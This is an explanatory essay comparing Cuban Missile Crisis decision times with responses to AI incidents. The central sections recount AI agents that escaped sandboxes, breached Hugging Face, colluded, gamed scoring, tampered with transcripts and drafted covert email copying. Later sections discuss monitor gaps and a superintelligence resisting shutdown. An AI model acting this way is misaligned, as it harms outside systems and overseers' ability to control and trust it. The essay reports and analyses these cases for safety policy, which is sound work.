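
If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology can speed up while people, their conversations and many of their institutions do not.

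If construction had been ten times faster during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two weeks that Carter expected the missile sites to need would have shrunk to about a day and a half. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy to the White House, more than a third of that time. Modern communications would remove most of that delay, but they would do much less to shorten the days of argument in which McNamara and others changed their minds.

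The 31 hours are an illustration of scale, and software research that is ten times faster would not by itself make diplomacy or construction ten times faster. For a danger that grows with AI progress, the reverse calculation is more useful. A committee that still took thirteen days to decide would see the following amount of change:

| Pace of progress | When it is reached after full automation | Today's progress in 13 days |
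|---|---|---|
| Today's | At the start | 13 days |
| Twice as fast | About 9.5 months | 26 days |
| Five times as fast | About 15 months | 65 days |
| Ten times as fast | About 17 months | 130 days |

The middle column uses the central numbers from Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace, thirteen days would bring more than four months' worth of today's progress, or almost one of the 4.5-month doublings in their calculation. The committee might start by discussing one AI system and finish after the company had built a considerably better one. In Hermann's terms, the committee's decision time could run out because the choice had changed.

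### Which safety work fits?

Safety work, like the radars and the vaccine, has to fit in the time available. The table gives rough times for several kinds of work. Only the length of a training run is a reported figure, from Chan and colleagues. The others are estimates based on what each task involves.

| Work | What it needs | Likely time | Fits into 13 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run, restrict access or restore an older model | A decision, and controls that already exist | Hours to days | Yes |
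| Train an existing model further | New examples, computing power and tests | Days to weeks | Sometimes |
| Train a new model | A new design and a full training run | Three months or more | No |
| Develop a new evaluation method | Research, and evidence that the method works | Months or more | Rarely |

Stopping a run is quick because it needs no new knowledge, and AI companies did it more than once in 2026. Deciding to stop may still take longer than stopping, especially if a rival would gain from the delay. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data center operators and AI companies prepare to pause particular research workloads. Restoring an older model helps only if the older model is safer, and restricting access does not recover copies that have already left the company.

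Further training is the fastest way to change how a model behaves, but its results are hard to check. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez in July 2026 that a capable system with the wrong goals might realize they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. After a week of further training, such a system could do well on tests either because the training had fixed the problem or because it had taught the system to conceal it. A new evaluation method might distinguish the two, but researchers would first have to show that it catches deliberately hidden failures.

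Starting again with a new model takes longest. If competitors continued at ten times today's pace during a three-month training run, they would make at least as much progress as they would in two and a half years at today's pace, and the safer model would be far behind when it was ready. A new run therefore makes most sense when other developers have slowed down too.

Kokotajlo expects the whole path to superintelligence to require several halts, and perhaps restarting some training runs with different designs. He thinks solving alignment will take more than three months and probably more than a year. He doubts that even a decade would be enough with only human researchers. This is one forecaster's opinion, based on a general argument rather than measurements. He argues that most hard problems take longer than three months, and that this one lacks quick, reliable feedback.

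### Can AI do the safety work?

Kokotajlo is more hopeful about AI systems doing the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking a hundred times faster, could solve the problem in a few years. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as it improves. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin describes this as moving AI labor from speeding up AI development to protecting against its dangers.

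Some evidence suggests that AI can do such research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem. They cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen and others. Weak-to-strong research is the study of how a weaker supervisor, such as a person, can train a stronger system. This problem is important for alignment, but success on it is only weak evidence of how much faster the whole field could go.

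Progress will probably be fastest where a computer can score the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked tasks that would take a person years or decades. For success nine times in ten, the forecast length falls to hours or days. Much alignment research is harder to check than software, and an undetected mistake could matter more.

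People also have reasons to check the work of today's AI systems. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system assigned to safety research could sabotage the training of its successors. Cotra describes the resulting dilemma, in which checking everything slows the work down but checking less may give AI systems the power to take over.

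Even trustworthy AI researchers would not shorten every step equally. Suppose a new safeguard needs 30 days of design, a 90-day training run and 30 days of testing, for a total of 150 days. All of these figures except the length of the training run are invented. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total falls to 123 days. If it also makes the testing ten times faster, the total falls to 96 days, 90 of which are the training run.

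## How fast were AI incidents answered in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their own AI agents entered computer systems without permission. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Both companies stopped some tests and training, repaired their defenses and started again. The dates they published show how long each step took.

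### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep agents off the open internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them with the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

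OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. Together with the company's later statements, it gives this sequence:

| Stage | Date | What happened | Days after 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| Discovery | 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 5 |
| | 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 8 |
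| | 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| Disclosure | 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| Decision | 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the evaluation and blocks new runs | 8–9 |
| | 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 |
| Repair | 20 July to late August | OpenAI rebuilds systems, restricts networks and expands monitoring | 9 to about 48 |
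| Resumption | 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest paused training run | 48 |

The attack was much faster than its discovery. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI took eight days to get the alert that led it to the attack, and that alert was about later activity against its own infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its records, so it might eventually have made the connection itself.

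OpenAI had earlier chances to act, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasizes:

- **26 May, 46 days before the breach.** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed such access and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- **27 June, 14 days before.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cyber evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
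- **5 July, 6 days before.** After an internal software service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.

OpenAI responded quickly to the third warning, bringing a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Engineers had closed the weakness they knew about, but the agents found another. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. A faster repair would not have helped with that, but keeping the evaluation stopped until someone had studied the agents' behavior might have.

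On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI later wrote that its newer monitoring system, which examines a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it rests on the company's own test on a case whose details it already knew.

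METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, independently investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unauthorized communication. Within four hours, they had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

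Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Outsiders have therefore checked the week of the attack more closely than the warnings of May and June, which the public knows about mostly from OpenAI.

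### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI reported that all work with the affected family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. In its 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model most responsible for the breach.

OpenAI also paused some training of models that had played no part in the attack. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped certain advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next major model. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back the larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, until OpenAI had set higher safety and security requirements. The largest run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach. On 1 September, OpenAI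 was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, a level its safety rules call "Critical." OpenAI slowed Astra's development and had confirmed the rating by 1 September. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release.

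The pause was long enough for OpenAI to prepare and run a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added tempting targets outside the assignment, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI had at most 43 days for this work, from 20 July to the publication of the results, and it could adapt an existing evaluation.

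Astra's good result is weaker evidence of what developers can do in six weeks. OpenAI attributes the model's improved behavior to several long-running projects and says many of the methods it applied after the breach were already in development. The test also covered only one kind of misbehavior, under artificial conditions.

### An Australian health portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government received a report about it 84 days later, on 10 September. That was 51 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

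It is unclear how much of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the access. The company had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, so staff may have found the case late and reported it soon afterwards, or found it early and taken weeks to check it. Monitoring would shorten the time taken to find a case, and a reporting deadline would shorten the time between finding and reporting it. Either way, the Australian officials could not look for damage or protect patients' information until they knew about the incident.

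### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In three cases, its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests took place in an outside company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. The models had been told they had no internet access.

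| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place |
| Discovery | From 23 July | Anthropic reviews records of its evaluations |
| Disclosure | 30 July | Anthropic reports the three incidents |
| | 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports another, from its own tests of an Anthropic model |
| Decision | After the incidents | Anthropic pauses external cyber evaluations, then some internal tests and training |
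| Repair | By 31 August | It adds real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
| Resumption | By 31 August | Cyber evaluations and most of the paused training are running again |

The April incident went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office points out that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that it gave no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Once the search began, Anthropic found and published the cases in a week. The records had existed all along, but Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of them.

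Anthropic has not said exactly when it suspended external cyber evaluations. If the suspension began with the review on 23 July, it lasted at most 39 days. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for "several weeks," and some of it was still paused on 31 August. Nolan (2026) notes that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have revealed such a pause before Anthropic did.

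During the pause, engineers built a classifier, an automated checker that can block an agent's attempt to leave its test environment before the action takes effect. They also adapted it for training, where they had to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Outside testers agreed to check each environment before use and confirm that every task had a permitted solution. Some measures needed new software, but others, such as telling a model plainly what it may not access, needed only a decision and a few sentences.

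Anthropic thinks training is part of the cause, and it had begun working on that months earlier. In February, after seeing signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), it undid three days of training on one model by going back to a version saved before the problem. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them.

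In early April, Anthropic started a separate security campaign and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams met the campaign's goals by early summer. They reduced access to sensitive systems and blocked most outgoing network traffic, but largely overlooked evaluations run by other companies, where the incidents occurred.

To test its explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models did not either. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can lead to harmful behavior elsewhere. It does not establish that this caused the incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged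 that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, but calls the subject "unsettled science."

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's repairs were tested again on 20 September, 23 days after it restarted its largest run. An agent running on a research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

| Stage | Date | What happened |
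|---|---|---|
| Event | 20 September | The agent gains internet access |
| Discovery | 20 September | OpenAI detects it within minutes, according to California's lawsuit |
| Decision | 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause |
| Disclosure | 25 September | OpenAI announces the pause |
| Repair | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI tests its defenses with teams of agents and fixes the flaws they find |
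| Resumption | 1 October | Training and internal use of its most advanced models restart |

Details of the detection come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI had cut its detection time from days to minutes but was still slow to act on the alert.

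OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard in August, when it wrote that it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. Two hours is about twice the total time those steps allow.

The public announcement made the reason for the pause hard to follow. It came just hours after OpenAI had said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to the Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). OpenAI later said that it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, so the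 pause began on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so the public did not know for three weeks that training had restarted.

OpenAI made useful repairs during the eleven days. It set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave sandboxes and reach the internet. Engineers then patched software and tightened network restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move toward keeping training and evaluation entirely offline. The agents probably searched much faster than human testers alone could have, but they also found serious weaknesses that the repairs of July and August had left.

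OpenAI said that none of the routes it found would have let agents easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

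One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time, which shows how a fix can exist for months without protecting users.

OpenAI also canceled a release. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. The release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Inc. Russia (2026), although OpenAI had not confirmed that any delay was connected to the incidents. A company can cancel a release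 with one decision, but it still needs a model that behaves better.

### Which steps took days, weeks or months?

The intervals differ greatly between cases, even for the same step:

| Step | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Anthropic | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the connection with the attack | Unknown | About 3 months for the earliest case | Minutes (alleged) |
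| Discovery to stopping the activity | 5.5 hours for the evaluation | Unknown | Unknown | 2 hours (alleged) |
| Discovery to disclosure | 1 day after making the connection | 84 days at most | 7 days at most | About 5 days |
| Pause to resumption | 2 weeks for some training; largest run restarted after 39 days | None known | 39 days at most for external evaluations | 11 days |

Once staff decided to stop something, they usually did so within hours. Repairing a known weakness took hours to days, and building and installing better monitoring took weeks. Changing how models behave took longest. Anthropic's freeze alone lasted a month and did not remove every faulty environment.

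Outside scrutiny was slower still. California opened its investigation in September and sued OpenAI 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his inquiries. OpenAI replied that it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). By mid-November, OpenAI had agreed to let four research organizations examine some of its internal models and monitoring systems, but it kept the right to withhold material.

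These cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that the companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. California says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control when the suit was filed but had told investigators of more than 80. Many of these may have been minor. The average recorded discovery time is probably also too short, because it excludes incidents that nobody has found yet.

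People can also find an incident without understanding it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected this was a side effect of training against another kind of attack but was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

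None of these incidents happened during an established intelligence explosion. AI was already doing part of the companies' research, but people still had weeks to investigate before a much more capable system arrived. At ten times today's pace, the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the breach would contain about three months of today's progress, and the 39 days before its largest run restarted would contain about thirteen months. Better AI monitoring might shorten both delays. But the agents of 2026 were mostly trying to complete tests, and they left extensive records. Their cases give little idea of how long it would take to discover a system that was systematically hiding its actions, or whether a company would pause for 39 days if a rival could gain a year's progress in that time.

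### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue." The Chinese government called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. The announcement came 67 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, though nothing suggests that this incident alone led to it.

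The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Public accounts do not yet show whether the channel is operating, which incidents the two sides would have to report, or how quickly. The Washington-Moscow hotline took 71 days to install after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement. An AI channel could use existing communications equipment, but agreeing on what counts as an incident may take longer than setting up the channel.

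Even a working channel could not have sped up the slowest steps in responding to the 2026 incidents. Anthropic did not know about its April incident for three months, so during that time the American government could not have learned of it from the company and warned China. Australia's experience suggests that after a company finds an incident, the news can still take weeks to reach a government, even between friendly countries.

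## What carries over from 1962 to an AI crisis?

The planned channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline of 1963. Writers on AI have also drawn on the missile crisis itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the crisis compressed into 31 hours to show how little time leaders might have. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as a precedent for a war over AI. They warn that a country racing toward superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

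Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

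The events of 1962 support this argument by suggesting that governments may risk war for much less than a decisive advantage. McNamara thought the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy risked war partly because he had publicly promised not to allow them. But the events also weaken the argument, because Kennedy had photographs to show the world and ships to stop. A president alarmed by a rival's software might have no convincing evidence to publish and no obvious place for a blockade.

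### A starting signal

Kennedy's crisis had a clear start, and an AI crisis could too. A company might discover that its agents have broken into another company's systems, or that someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After receiving an alert in July 2026, OpenAI took about a day to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

Officials might also notice the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest watching the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvements such as more efficient algorithms.

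But these numbers could rise every month without any particular day being clearly the beginning. Companies also use their newest systems internally first, so much of the change could happen out of sight. People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a system has crossed one.

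Officials in that position would be more like McCone in August 1962, when he suspected missiles but had no photograph, than like the ExComm in October. A theft or a break-in is more likely than a gradual acceleration to produce evidence like the U-2 photographs.

### Who could give the order?

In 1962 one man could choose between a blockade and an air strike. The head of an AI company has similar power over the company's systems, and the pauses of 2026 showed that staff can stop a training run within hours of a decision. If one company had a long lead, its chief executive and the president could together make most of the urgent choices.

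Without such a lead, stopping one company would leave the others running. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though probably few of them were close to the leading companies. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. General LeMay thought the blockade would lead to war, but he could not lawfully bomb Cuba on his own authority, whereas an AI company that disagrees with a rival's pause can keep working.

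A government could speed up decisions by taking power over all the companies, but this would also make a bad leader more dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let officials slow down every developer except a favored one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single American project, includes an internal coup among the crises to plan for, because a handful of overseers could gain unprecedented power.

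### An opponent that wants to survive

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, and this made a settlement possible. The United States and China have a similar common interest, because if either lost control of superintelligence, it could endanger everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, its coded locks for nuclear weapons. They think countries should share methods of aligning AI for the same reason. This would help even without a treaty, because one country could do the research and give the results away.

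They also doubt that China is already racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Washington may have more room to cooperate with Beijing than it had with Moscow in October 1962, when the missiles were already in Cuba.

However, a common interest in survival may not be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger is also a reason to race, because a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety.

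The comparison fails more completely if the opponent is an AI system. Kennedy could ask Thompson how Khrushchev was likely to react, because Thompson had known him for years. Nobody would know a new kind of AI as well, and it might harm people without being hostile, for example by using resources they need.

Rendall and colleagues describe a possible standoff in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both sides might then have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Bargaining may still be possible with a system that has something to lose, but a system with copies in many places would lose little if people switched off one copy.

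### How quickly is the danger growing?

American analysts could watch the missile sites develop from one flight to the next. People can also measure some of the growth in AI. In 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gave three rough annual rates:

- Developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power for notable training runs each year.
- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third.
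- Improvements after the main training made models roughly three times as efficient again, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic.

Together these imply that effective computing power grows more than thirtyfold a year. Large data centers are also hard to hide, so inspectors could have an easier time finding them than the analysts who tried to find warheads in ordinary vans.

But only the first rate depends on equipment that an inspector can count, and even that rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022 to 2024. A software-driven intelligence explosion could happen inside buildings that look the same from week to week.

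As Rendall and colleagues put it, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Some systems can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Two governments might look at the same evidence, disagree about who is ahead, and both expect to win a war.

American estimates in 1962 were imperfect too. On 27 October the analysts probably thought far more missiles were ready than the Soviet commander did. But each launcher could fire only one missile at a time, so the number of launchers put an upper limit on even a bad estimate. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for an AI system that is improving its successors.

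### Which choices can people reverse?

Kennedy liked the quarantine partly because he could begin with very little force and add more later. A pause in AI training has the same advantage. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training after an eleven-day pause in September, apparently without lasting damage to the work. Pausing only particular research workloads, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would be less disruptive than shutting down whole data centers. The quarantine was similarly narrow at first, covering offensive weapons but not fuel.

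A company that pauses can restart its computers, but it may not recover its lead. A theft of model weights is even harder to undo, because nobody can recall every copy. Chan and colleagues also give the example of AI that helps someone design a virus. The virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could simply shut down a superintelligent system. Such a system would have a strong incentive to prevent this, and might copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running. The argument depends on abilities well beyond those of the agents of 2026, which people did manage to stop. If the argument is right, a pause would work best before anyone has clear proof that one is necessary.

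### When companies hold the evidence

In 1962, the American government owned the film from the U-2. In an AI crisis, Chan and colleagues write, much of the data needed to detect an intelligence explosion will exist only inside the companies automating their research. The nearest equivalent in 1962 would have been Lockheed, the U-2's manufacturer, keeping the photographs and deciding when to show them to Kennedy.

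Companies understand their own systems best, and they can stop a test without waiting for a cabinet meeting. But a company that reports a danger may have to delay a product or help a competitor. Australia's 84-day wait shows how long a government can remain uninformed, whatever the reason.

Existing laws only partly solve this. Chan and colleagues cite laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, and conclude that current reporting rules either inadequately cover internal AI research or do not specify what companies must report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Governments could also place independent reviewers inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants.

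### AI systems as advisers

In an AI crisis, officials may use AI to read computer logs, predict a rival's response or compare options, and the system they use could have the same fault they are investigating. Kennedy's advisers made mistakes, but no adviser was a possible cause of the crisis.

There is a reasonable case for using AI anyway. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and avoid some human errors of judgment. It could also save time when time is short. But they warn that officials may trust AI too much in a crisis, and that an adversary could manipulate it.

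Chan and colleagues say that reliably using AI to oversee other AI is still an unsolved problem. They report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Investigators would therefore need records that an AI system cannot change, and a way to check any summary it writes of them.

Before the latest models existed, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, argued that AI designed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) later put three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total.

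Payne modeled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. One leader was young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks abroad. The other had risen from humble origins and was fond of dramatic gestures. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as in the recorded ExComm meetings.

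Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and the other side could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

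Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The results below leave out wins in games between copies of the same model:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
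| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7%, by choice |

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game that had one. In one of those games it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. A model that looks cautious in ordinary tests might therefore give very different advice when officials tell it that time is running out.

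In Payne's study, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. In 1962, by contrast, both leaders made concessions, and Kennedy privately agreed to remove missiles he already wanted gone.

The rules explain some of this difference. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, there was no obvious way to score well with a bargain like the one of October 1962, in which Khrushchev protected Cuba and Kennedy got rid of the missiles.

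Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but the share with actual nuclear use may be lower. He appears to count every action at or above that level of escalation, including a threat of strategic attack, which does not involve firing anything.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the stories that contained them. No people played the same game for comparison. All three models are older than today's leading ones. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that every simulation was in English.

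A larger study found nuclear choices much less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different real countries as the decision-maker. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

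These percentages are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each game in Payne's study contains many turns and counts as nuclear after a single nuclear choice. The models in the benchmark also answered a single question, with no opponent escalating against them. The benchmark's multiple-choice format makes answers easy to compare, but an adviser would not normally work that way.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a president than the average. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. Kennedy's advisers also changed their minds, but they had seen new photographs and argued for several days in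 between.

### Preparing before a crisis

Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They recommend emergency plans for loss of control, international instability and severe effects on jobs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists two earlier works on loss of control: a report from the research organization RAND and a "playbook" from the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

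*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for general nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The new plans would cover crises such as the theft of model weights, a rival's threat to attack, and a pause in American AI training because of imminent catastrophe. The project is hypothetical, so nobody has tested these plans in practice.

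A detailed plan can also be too specific to fit the action a president wants to take. In October 1962 the Pentagon had plans to attack Cuba but none for the limited strike on the missiles that Kennedy first wanted. A plan for an AI crisis could have the same problem if it explained only how to shut down an entire company and the president needed to isolate one data center.

A plan also needs people with the authority to use it. China already has a legal framework that assigns responsibilities in emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its four phases, in which officials try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs of one, respond, and rebuild. The paper proposes adding thresholds, planned safety measures and tests for dangerous AI abilities to the first two phases. China has used the general framework since the early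 2000s, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle an AI system that had escaped control.

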